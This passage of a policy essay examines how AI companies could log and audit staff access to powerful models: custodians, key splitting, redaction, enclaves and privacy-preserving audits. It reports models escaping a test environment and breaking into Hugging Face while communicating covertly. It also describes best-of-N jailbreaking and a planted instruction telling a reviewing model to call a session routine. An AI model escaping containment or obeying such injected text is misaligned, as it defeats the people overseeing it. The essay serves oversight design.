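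This gap is surprising after $3 billion in penalties. Firms that settled often had to hire consultants to review their policies, and those consultants could have sampled the same group of phones twice, a year apart. An AI company could do something similar cheaply by surveying staff anonymously about how often they use AI tools outside the approved ones, once before it introduces a stricter log and again six months later. People may lie even in an anonymous survey, but a sharp rise in reported use would still be a warning.

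### Making the logged route the easy one

For years, bank staff texted daily even though the banks' policies prohibited it. They probably did so because clients and colleagues already used WhatsApp and the approved channel was less convenient, though the orders don't include an explanation.

Logging access to a frontier model need not slow anyone down, since saving an entry takes milliseconds, but waiting for a person to approve access can take hours. If Reyes needs R-9 for ten minutes and approval takes until the afternoon, she and everyone else on her project have a reason to look for another way in. An approval that lasts all day, like hers, helps. The company should also offer its usual coding tools through the gateway, at the usual speed, and track how long people wait for approval.

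Worry about being watched drives people away, as inconvenience does. An employee who expects the boss to read every prompt will take awkward questions elsewhere, even harmless ones. Keeping the content in a locked store, as suggested earlier, should ease that worry.

The phrase "business as such" left bankers to judge, for each message, whether the firm needed to keep it. A gateway spares staff this judgement for the company's own models because it records every request, but they would still have to make it when asking another company's chatbot for help with a memo. A rule that staff could follow without a lawyer might require all AI use for work to go through the gateway. The company could buy access to rival models and offer them there too.

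At JPMorgan, the supervisors meant to enforce the policy were breaking it, so reports up the chain of command would have gone to the offenders. Whoever checks executives' use of models should therefore not answer to those executives, and every sample of accounts or devices should include the executives' own.

A reviewer can also look for people who rarely appear in the log. Suppose most of the staff type around 50 prompts a day, as assumed earlier, and the chief executive's account shows two in a month. The chief executive may dislike chatbots or have an assistant type the prompts. Otherwise, the chief executive is sending prompts through another channel, and the reviewer should ask which one.

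### Substitutes for a logged model

Someone who avoids the log on R-9 usually has to accept a worse alternative, whereas a banker who avoids the firm's email can send the same message by WhatsApp.

| Substitute | What the user gives up | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's public model | Unreleased abilities; help with requests that the model refuses | The other company |
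| An open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a private machine | Some ability, and the convenience of a managed service | Possibly nobody |
| A colleague who runs the prompt | Secrecy from that colleague | The company's log, under the colleague's name |

The quality of the substitute depends on the task. A rival's public model may give nearly as good advice as R-9 on outmanoeuvring a regulator, but finding unknown flaws in a bank's software, with no refusals, might require R-9 itself. The log is therefore much less effective at capturing requests for ordinary advice, but it remains effective for abilities that people can't get elsewhere, which are also the ones that would give a small group of insiders an advantage over everyone else. If a free download works as well as R-9, an insider can easily avoid the log, but access to R-9 then gives them little advantage.

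The colleague is harder to deal with. If a researcher runs a few prompts for an executive, the log records only the researcher's name, as with the Georgia deputy who searched number plates for a co-worker. If the researcher's own use is unlogged, there is no entry. The company can require staff who run a prompt for someone else to name that person in the declared purpose. Few people would volunteer the chief executive's name, but a researcher who wants to refuse such a request could point to the rule.

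### A conversation with only one copy

The comparison with banks fails when it comes to how the JPMorgan case began. A text message leaves copies on two phones, and the sender controls only one of them. A prompt to R-9 leaves a copy on the company's servers and perhaps another on the user's laptop. If an executive has had logging switched off and the laptop wiped, there is no client or trader with another copy.

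Inspecting a sample of devices also works less well. A search of a private laptop could turn up an open-weight model, since the file is large, but owning one is legal and common. The prompts may be gone, because software that runs a model locally doesn't have to save them. Investigators would have to rely more on the results, such as attack code or an unusually well-informed plan. If the session ran on the company's machines, they could also use the unexplained chip time described earlier.

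Two of the substitutes involve a second party. Another AI company may keep the transcript and could produce it under a subpoena, unless the customer's contract provides for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs. A colleague who ran the prompts remembers doing so and can report it. An insider who has thought about this will prefer the private machine, because it involves no second party.

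## Choosing who holds the records

Cryptography can prove that somebody destroyed a log but cannot restore it. Whether the evidence survives and whether anyone uses it depend on the custodian, the person or body that holds the records or the keys to them.

### Five tests for a custodian

A custodian should be independent of the people whose access it records. One can check this by asking who pays the custodian, who can dismiss it and who decides on its next contract. Anthropic has strict independence rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have a family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone at the company.

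A custodian also has to understand the entries. The specimen entry for Ana Reyes means little to someone who does not know what a cyber filter does or whether project EV-311 needed it switched off. To test this, a company could give each candidate a few hundred specimen entries, including some that show misuse, and count how many of those the candidate finds.

Resistance to pressure is a separate test from independence, because an independent body can give in when someone threatens it. A small charity might not survive a lawsuit, for example, whereas life tenure lets a judge ignore an angry phone call.

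The records would attract spies, so the custodian needs good security. It should give each person only the access the job requires, share as little data as possible, and let access expire, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators.

Finally, the custodian must be able to act on its findings, for example by publishing them, alerting a regulator or suspending an account. An auditor who can only report to the chief executive can do little if the chief executive misuses access.

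The table rates ten candidates to hold the records of a large American AI company. The ratings are rough judgements. The first two columns each cover part of a candidate's resistance to pressure.

| Candidate | Can withstand the chief executive | Can withstand the government | Understands the entries | Security | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | No | Partly | Yes | Good | Over ordinary staff |
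| Internal audit | Partly | Partly | Yes | Good | Reports to the board |
| Board or controlling nonprofit | Partly | Partly | Only with staff | Fair | Strong |
| Outside auditor | Partly | Partly | Yes | Fair | Weak, unless a law adds some |
| Cloud provider | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Good | Can switch off the chips |
| Customer | Yes | Varies | Partly | Varies | Can cancel the contract |
| Government institute | Yes | No | Yes | Good | Strong, if a law grants it |
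| Legislature | Yes | Partly | Only with staff | Weak | Strong but slow |
| Court | Yes | Mostly | No | Fair | Strong, once there is a case |
| Rival company | Yes | Partly | Yes | Good | Weak |

### Custodians inside the company

A security team knows what normal use looks like and can cut off Reyes's account within minutes. But the team works for the executives, and it can lose evidence without bad intent.

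OpenAI lost some records in 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models' agents had been communicating through an improvised message board. They crashed the service that hosted the board, and OpenAI inadvertently wiped the board when it rebuilt the service. Rebuilding a server could just as easily erase evidence against a person, unless somebody else has a copy.

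Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit department, which checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI company could set one up. Its auditors would check, among other things, whether logging captures the relevant interactions. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills for this. Logging systems change more slowly than models, so findings about them stay valid longer than findings about a model's behaviour. By design, internal auditors have unrestricted access to internal information, which outsiders rarely get.

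Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett (2024), an early advocate of internal audit at AI companies, who warns that auditors' independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving firms led by their founders. If a founder chooses most of the board, the auditors report mainly to people the founder chose. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief auditor on the staff and specialists from outside. The specialists have less to fear from the founder, and the chief auditor can decide how much sensitive material each of them sees.

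A board, unlike an auditor, can dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI, the nonprofit that controls the company has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safety measures and halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and had met no pushback. This is good evidence that such a body can use its powers, though the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays.

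Not For Private Gain supports the committee but doubts that it can do the job. The committee's members are all part-time, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. Part-time directors cannot read two million entries a day, but they could hold part of a key and receive reports from people who do.

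### Auditors, cloud providers, customers and rivals

Outside auditors currently have the most political support. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that Illinois's AI safety law goes further than California's and New York's by including a yearly independent audit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Two of the three main bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, also rely on independent organisations to check models. An audit firm can hire people who understand the entries, and its reputation suffers if it misses a scandal.

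The usual objection is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

Anthropic has suggested a weaker remedy in a draft bill it pitched to Congress. The bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a bonus for favourable results, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would give evaluators some power to act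 by requiring them to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Anthropic's policy on outside reviewers is stricter about money than its draft bill. Anthropic avoids reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with it and similar companies, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each choice. Anthropic gives reviewers its risk report and redacts only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticise its conduct as long as they reveal nothing confidential.

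These reviewers do not hold a log, however. Under the policy, they receive the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but they are not guaranteed access to the records behind the report. They would probably learn about an executive's misuse of a model only if someone at Anthropic had already found it and written it down. The review is compulsory only when the Trust requests one, or when the report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

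A cloud provider has the chips, the billing records and the ability to turn off the service. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud providers should keep records for AI regulators, check what their customers do and enforce the rules. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, so the largest providers would lose money if they exposed a scandal at those companies. An AI company that runs its own data centres has no outside provider to keep the records.

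Customers have the strongest motive to check a log, at least when it covers their own data, and Anthropic already gives some customers a record of staff access to their data. When Reyes uses R-9 inside the company, there is no customer to check the log. When a government agency uses a restricted model, the agency is the customer, and it would be monitoring itself if it alone kept the log.

Rival companies understand the entries as well as anyone and have a motive to look for misconduct. Google's discovery of Symantec's false certificates shows how useful a powerful outsider can be. But a rival that could read R-9's transcripts would learn about unreleased research, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Two companies that hold each other's records might also agree to keep quiet about both. A rival is therefore best suited to holding an encrypted copy that it cannot read.

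### Government institutes and legislatures

A government institute can hire specialists with security clearances, and a law can give it powers that no private auditor has. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go furthest in this direction. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

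The draft would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed internally or released. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three bills. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, wants outsiders to check the companies' work.

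The evaluators' job is to test models, and that alone does not entitle them to read a log of who used one. But an evaluator who works in the building every day could notice that a team has a model nobody submitted for testing, and Congress could give evaluators access to the logs by adding one clause to the bill. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it this month.

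Recent events in the US are a reason not to let a government institute hold the records. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finished in August. The president's staff might therefore be able to get access to a log that the centre held, though none of this proves that the centre has altered a finding to please anyone.

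A legislature includes opponents of the government, who want to expose its abuses. Forethought recommends sharing usage information with legislators and building up technical expertise within the legislature. Most legislators are not engineers, so they would need that expertise. Legislators also leak information, and a party with a large majority may protect its own leader. A small permanent office controlled jointly by the two main parties would meet these objections better than a committee whose chair can block an inquiry.

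### The court order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can force a company to keep records even if the judge cannot interpret them. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared it was deleting evidence.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode that practice for most ChatGPT users and many business customers, but not for ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI challenged the order as a threat to its users' privacy and lost in June. The judge also rejected a request to join the case from a ChatGPT user who called the order mass surveillance.

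The two sides later agreed that OpenAI no longer had to save new logs as of 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld that order in January 2026.

One judge without a technical staff stopped OpenAI, a company with hundreds of millions of users, from deleting records, which is strong evidence that courts have the power to act. But the order came only because somebody had already sued, and OpenAI itself still held the records. A dishonest executive could have ignored the order and hoped nobody would notice.

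The case also shows the risk of storing content. Users had typed those 20 million conversations for their own purposes, and the transcripts became evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles. Once a log of privileged access exists, litigants can ask for it in cases about patents, dismissals or divorce. A court will usually limit what they get, but the holder can hand over only material that still exists.

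### When the chief executive controls the budget

An executive who cannot edit a log may still be able to cut funding for the people who read it. Security teams, internal auditors and most outside auditors are paid by the company. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a similar position, because its agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware requires the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs.

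American securities law used to contain a partial answer. From 1997, a broker that kept records only electronically had to appoint an outside party that could download them. That party promised regulators in writing to supply the records on request, so a broker could not defeat an inspection by refusing to log in. Brokers complained about the cost and about giving an outsider access to their systems.

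In 2022 the SEC let broker-dealers designate a senior executive, instead of an outside party, to give regulators access to their records. The executive must be able to produce the records personally or through a specialist on the staff, and can name a few deputies. This makes sense for an ordinary inspection, in which the regulator mainly needs someone who knows the system. It would work poorly at an AI company, because the chief executive could dismiss the designated executive and the deputies at once.

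There seems to be no well-known case in which an outside party had to hand over records against a broker's will, so it is hard to say how well the older rule would have worked if a broker had resisted. It did not help with the bankers' text messages, which had never entered the system.

An AI company could adopt the older rule with some changes. The outside custodian should hold its own copy of the log, because the company could easily cancel a login to its own system. The company should pay for several years in advance, into an account from which it cannot withdraw the money. It should need a second body's consent to dismiss the custodian, and the custodian should have to tell the regulator about any late payment.

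Cutting the budget would then hurt the reviewers more than the records. At the storage prices assumed earlier, five copies of a year's metadata would cost about $125 a month, and five copies of the full content about $11,250. A university or an audit firm could pay for the metadata storage itself while it looked for new funding.

### When the government is the danger

A log that exposes abuse also shows who used the model and what they wanted from it, information that would be very useful to a government trying to stay in power illegally.

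Sharing access more widely makes the problem worse. Forethought recommends that if an AI with exceptional skill in political strategy is too risky to release publicly, company employees, board members, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of every political party should still have access to it. Suppose an opposition legislator asks such a model how parliament could overturn an emergency decree and which officials might refuse to enforce it. The log contains the legislator's name, the time and the declared purpose, and a vault contains the transcript. A government that could read these records would learn the opposition's plans and possible allies.

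The government could obtain the records through a court order, a secret national security demand or a raid on the data centre. Encryption helps against a raid if nobody in the building has the whole key. The best protection against legal demands is not to have the records. The company could delete their content after a year and replace legislators' names with codes that only the legislature can match to people.

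Deletion would also protect a usurper, whose own prompts would disappear on the same schedule. A better approach is to keep separate archives of the executive branch's, the legislature's and the company's use, each encrypted with its own key. If soldiers surrounded parliament, the key holders could destroy the key to the legislature's archive and keep the one to the executive's. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as such an emergency, because destroying a key is otherwise a crime or a cover-up.

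### Whistleblowers

The log that records an executive's misuse of a model will often also record the person who reports it. In 2017 the National Security Agency used its internal records to trace a leaked report on Russian hacking. Six people had printed it, and a check of their work computers found that one, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the news site that received it. Winner was sentenced to more than five years in prison. An AI company could use its logs in the same way to identify even an employee who had reported lawfully to a regulator.

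Metadata alone may be enough for an executive to identify who complained about them. If an engineer looked up the executive's sessions with R-9 on Monday and a regulator asked about them on Thursday, the executive would need only the list of people who had viewed those records to find the likely source. An engineer who also asked the company's own model to help draft the complaint would have left even more evidence.

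Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, gives them more than one possible recipient and promises to protect them from retaliation. If the report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient will be a member of the board. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive.

Custodians can add some protection by requiring a written reason for every search of the log and refusing any search whose purpose is to find out who reported something. They should also log the searches, in a part of the log that the executives cannot read. The company's reporting channel should run outside the gateway, so that sending a complaint creates no log entry. These rules would not stop an executive who has a private copy of the metadata, which is a reason to limit the security team's copy to a few months.

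### Splitting the key

Since every candidate fails at least one test, a company can divide the job among several of them. It could give each of five bodies a full encrypted copy of the log and split the key so that any three of them together can read it.

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola of the kind drawn at school. Suppose the key is 42. The software picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 42, for example

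y = 42 + 5x + 2x²

and gives each body one point on it, called a share. For x = 1 to 5, the shares are 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117. The first three bodies can recover the key by calculating 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers.

Two bodies cannot recover the key, because many parabolas pass through their two points and cross the axis at different heights. With whole numbers as small as these, two bodies could still work out that the key is even. Real systems therefore use only the remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two bodies learn nothing about the key from their shares.

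How many bodies have to collude depends on what they want to do and on how many shares the key requires:

| Aim | Any 2 of 5 can read | Any 3 of 5 can read | Any 4 of 5 can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Block others from reading | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Make every copy unreadable by destroying shares | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Destroy every copy | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a threshold of three, any three of the five bodies can read the records together. Any three can also block reading by refusing, because only two shares remain. All five would have to cooperate to destroy every copy, but three can achieve nearly the same result by destroying their shares, since nobody can then decrypt the surviving copies. Keeping five copies therefore protects mainly against fires, raids and rebuilt servers, and less than it seems to against deliberate destruction.

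A company can use different thresholds for different records. Reading metadata could require two shares, which would make the metadata easy to investigate and hard to suppress. Reading the content of prompts could require three shares, or four for legislators' prompts.

The numbers hold only if the five bodies decide independently. If each had an independent 10% chance of turning dishonest in a given year, the chance of three or more doing so would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian. If one person can give orders to three of them, the chance goes back up to 10%.

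The five bodies should generate the key together, using a procedure that gives each of them a share without anyone ever holding the whole key. If one party created the key and then split it, that party would have seen all of it. The gateway can then encrypt entries with a matching public key, which cannot decrypt them. To read a transcript, three of the bodies each apply their share to that transcript alone and send the result to the investigator. If they pooled their shares instead, whoever assembled the key could read the entire archive from then on. The bodies can also replace their shares every month without changing the key, so a thief would have to steal three shares within the same month.

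An American AI company might choose its own internal audit department, an outside audit firm, a congressional office run jointly by both parties, a court-appointed officer, and the UK AI Security Institute as record holders. The chief executive could pressure the first two, but it takes three holders to read or block anything. A president would have some influence over Congress and rather less over the court.

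With valid legal orders, however, the US government could compel all four American bodies to cooperate. Keeping the government out by design would require three holders abroad, and neither the company nor the government is likely to let three foreign bodies read unreleased research. The company could make an exception for the legislators' archive, which contains little research, and place most of that archive's shares with holders in allied countries.

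The arrangement is weakest if the chief executive and the government work together. They could reach the same four bodies without much resistance from the company's lawyers. The British institute would still have a complete copy of the log, but could not read any of it with only one share.

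## Auditing the log without exposing users or trade secrets

The custodians can keep the log from the chief executive, but auditors still have to learn enough from it to find misuse, and every extra reader could leak it. Auditors can answer most of their questions with only a small part of the log. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar problem with their customers' prompts in 2026.

### What the records reveal

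Prompts reveal the most, including unpublished research and clients' plans. When a lawyer asks a model to compare two merger agreements, anyone who reads the prompt learns who the client is and what it plans to buy.

Metadata alone can reveal trade secrets. Ana Reyes's specimen entry contains none of her prompt, but it shows that the company has a model called R-9, that the model runs without refusals and that Northgate Evaluations is testing how well it can hack. A competitor could learn much more from a month of entries. If an unfamiliar weights hash appears on Monday and 40 people are using it by Friday, the company probably has a new model. The chip time of a fine-tuning job shows roughly how big the job was. A secret project can also be revealed by who is working on it, for example if two lawyers, the finance chief and a chip designer all start citing the same ticket.

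Replacing names with codes gives users limited protection, because colleagues can easily recognise the one person who starts at five in the morning and only ever works on EV-311.

### The 2026 dispute over customers' prompts

Many banks, hospitals and law firms buy AI under zero data retention. Automated filters can still check a request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with last week's requests, which the provider no longer has. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these terms for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. (Fable is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and is on general sale.)

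Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping prompts and answers on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Under the June rule, Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud provider stored prompts and answers for 30 days. Automated systems read them, but Anthropic's staff could not, except in cases such as a flag from those systems. Even then, only a few approved reviewers had access, and each access was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not suppress or alter. The content was deleted after 30 days unless the systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

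Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, which predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a supplier keep data for 30 days if it has a lawful basis and a suitable contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore goes too far when it reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including the GDPR. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific objections. A firm that lets another vendor store its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many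 firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers already have clearance for that work.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. In an example from an OpenAI policy head quoted by Axios, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about which security tools can detect an intruder. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text, for example to appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

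Thirteen days later Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The text is stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's systems analyse a rolling window of this text for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the public beta opened on 23 November, and the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, and that the cloud provider runs the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments.

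Anthropic has not dropped the June rule, despite CX Today's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days as the default minimum retention period for six models, including Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Eligible businesses can use the three Fable models, but not Mythos, with zero retention for a limited time while they move to the new system.

The table shows the main arrangements as of late November 2026.

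| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What software reads | Which people can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day default | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The same, or the customer if eligible | All retained text | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (beta) | Customer | Customer | A rolling window of traffic | Customer's staff |
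| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer | Related requests together | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI | Not specified in the terms | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | Not specified in the terms | Requests, to flag possible violations | OpenAI's reviewers, for flagged content |

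In its August preview, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to text it stored for them, but its current terms for Private Retention mention only "encrypted" logs. OpenAI can also, with written notice, withdraw zero retention from a customer for a specific model and impose one of the last two arrangements instead. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Customers without any of these special terms get 30-day logs by default.

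### Applying the schemes to staff

All these terms cover customers' use of models. They do not oblige either company to record or review what its own employees do.

Automated review carries over easily, because software can read every prompt and pass on very little. A monitoring model could compare Reyes's prompts with her ticket and report only that three sessions on Tuesday did not match it, with a severity score. No human would then read most of her colleagues' prompts.

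Giving the customer control of monitoring does not carry over to an AI developer's own staff. When an alert concerns an employee at a bank, the bank's security team can investigate without much fear of that employee, and Anthropic also expects a report. When an alert concerns an executive at Anthropic, the same company stores the text, runs the monitor and employs the reviewer. Alerts about a developer's staff should therefore go to an outside custodian as well as to the developer's security team.

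Contractors need separate treatment. If Northgate used R-9 under a scheme like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the only full transcripts would be stored in Northgate's own cloud account. If an evaluator there had lent someone a login, the evaluator's employer would hold the evidence. An AI company would do better to store transcripts of guardrail-free sessions where the user's employer does not control them.

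When Anthropic preserves a customer's content for an investigation, it re-encrypts it under a key other than the customer's and records this in the log that shows customers when its staff have read their data. Custodians could do the same as soon as they open a case about an employee, so that the suspect's department could no longer destroy the evidence by destroying a key.

### Commitments and redacted entries

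The simplest way to hide a log entry without giving up the ability to check it is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The company publishes

c = H( salt ‖ value )

where the value might be a name, the salt is a fresh random number and H is a hash function. To open the commitment, the company reveals the salt and the value, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The company cannot open it to a different name, because that would require two inputs with the same hash.

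The salt prevents guessing, which would be even easier with names than with the short prompts described earlier. A laptop can hash the names of all 3,000 employees and find the match in a fraction of a second. A 128-bit salt multiplies the number of guesses by about 3 × 10³⁸. Each commitment needs its own salt. If the company used one salt for a whole month, all of Reyes's entries that month would have the same hash in the name field, and an auditor could count them and study her working hours without knowing who she was.

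An auditor who sees an opened field learns its value and nothing about the other fields. The weakness is that anyone who destroys the salts makes the entries impossible to open, so custodians should hold copies of the salts.

The company can also redact an entry field by field. The logging service can commit separately to each of the specimen entry's 16 fields, arrange the commitments in a small Merkle tree, and use the top value of that tree to represent the entry in the main log. The company can then show an auditor the time and the safeguards, with hashes in place of the other fields. Proving that one field belongs to the entry takes four hashes, or 128 bytes, and the usual proof connects the entry to the main log's tree head. The auditor can be sure that the visible fields are original and that the hidden ones still exist.

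A company that redacts its own log chooses what to hide, and it will be tempted to hide whatever looks bad. So the company and the auditor should agree in advance on which fields will stay visible. Redaction also leaves patterns visible, so a competitor who saw only the times and chip-seconds could still spot a large training job.

### Queries inside an enclave

The auditor can query the log without receiving its entries. A secure enclave loads the log, checks it against the tree head, runs the auditor's program and releases only the answer, a single number or word. The auditor has to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the machine, since the physical attacks on enclaves described earlier apply here too.

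*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such an audit for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants must not learn the scoring rules, because they would tailor their applications to the model, but an appeals board must be able to check that the agency followed them. An enclave runs the model and signs a record that links the hash of the application, the model and scoring rules, the time and the result. The board checks the attestation and confirms that the record responds to a fresh challenge, not an old one. Bicakci builds on earlier proposals for attestable audits, which run a model's safety tests inside an enclave so that outsiders can confirm which model was tested.

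Bicakci cautions that an evaluation can still be unfair even when attestation shows that the declared model processed the declared input. For an access log, the signed record would link the tree head, the hash of the auditor's program, the time and the answer. The enclave should get the tree head from the witnesses. Otherwise the company could give it an old log, or a second version with damaging entries removed, and the enclave would run the program correctly but produce the wrong answer.

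Enclaves are also the most practical place to answer questions about content, such as whether any prompt in project EV-311 targeted a real company. A language model inside the enclave can read the prompts and release only a count. But the person under suspicion wrote those prompts and could have added a line telling any reviewing model to classify the session as routine. Grant applicants could do the same in their applications. Bicakci's design reduces this risk without eliminating it. It strips out hidden text, looks for phrases that resemble instructions, and records what it finds as evidence.

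Answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an auditor asks how many people used R-9 on Tuesday, and then how many outside Northgate did. If the answers are 14 and 13, and Reyes is Northgate's only evaluator, the auditor knows that she used it. The custodians should therefore review and log each question, and refuse any that would single somebody out unless a case is open.

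### Totals with added noise

Differential privacy protects against this kind of subtraction by adding random error to each published total. The standard definition requires that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and less accuracy.

In the earlier example, 62 people use models with refusals turned off. One person can change this count by at most 1. The usual method adds a random error to the count, and the chance that the error exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). With ε at 0.5, the published figure falls within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time, so readers might see 59 or 65 but would still notice a fall from 62 to 2.

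Counting entries is harder because one person with a team of agents can add thousands. If the company counted at most 1,000 entries per person, it would need 1,000 times as much noise, and the published total could easily be off by several thousand. That error may be tolerable for a total of 41,000 entries a day.

Repeated publication also weakens privacy, because readers can average out the random errors added to the figures. Twelve monthly figures at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 6 in the worst case. That is a weak guarantee, because including or removing one protected record could change the probability of a given set of published figures by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400.

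Adding random noise suits figures released to journalists and legislators, but they then have to trust whoever draws the random numbers. A company that disliked this month's figure could draw again until it got one it liked, or blame the noise for a real change. To prevent redraws, an enclave could draw the numbers, or the company could commit to them before the month begins, with a custodian contributing half of the randomness. Noise is useless for catching one offender because it is designed to hide the difference that one person makes.

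### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, one person wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always tell whether he swapped them, but someone who is bluffing has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is which colour.

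Proofs about logs apply the same principle to equations. Software turns the question into a long list of simple equations that hold only if the answer is right and the hidden entries match the published tree head. A hash function generates the challenges in place of the friend, so the company can make the proof alone and anybody can check it later. The auditor learns only the answer and does not have to trust the company's hardware, but does have to trust that the equations express the right question. In some systems the auditor also has to trust that somebody destroyed a secret used during setup, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

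Bicakci considers proofs about language models with tens of billions of weights computationally prohibitive. Computing on encrypted data, which also hides the inputs, is impractical for large models by several orders of magnitude. An AI company therefore cannot expect to use either method to prove that a model checked every prompt and found nothing. Proving who used what takes far less computation, because it requires only hashes and comparisons.

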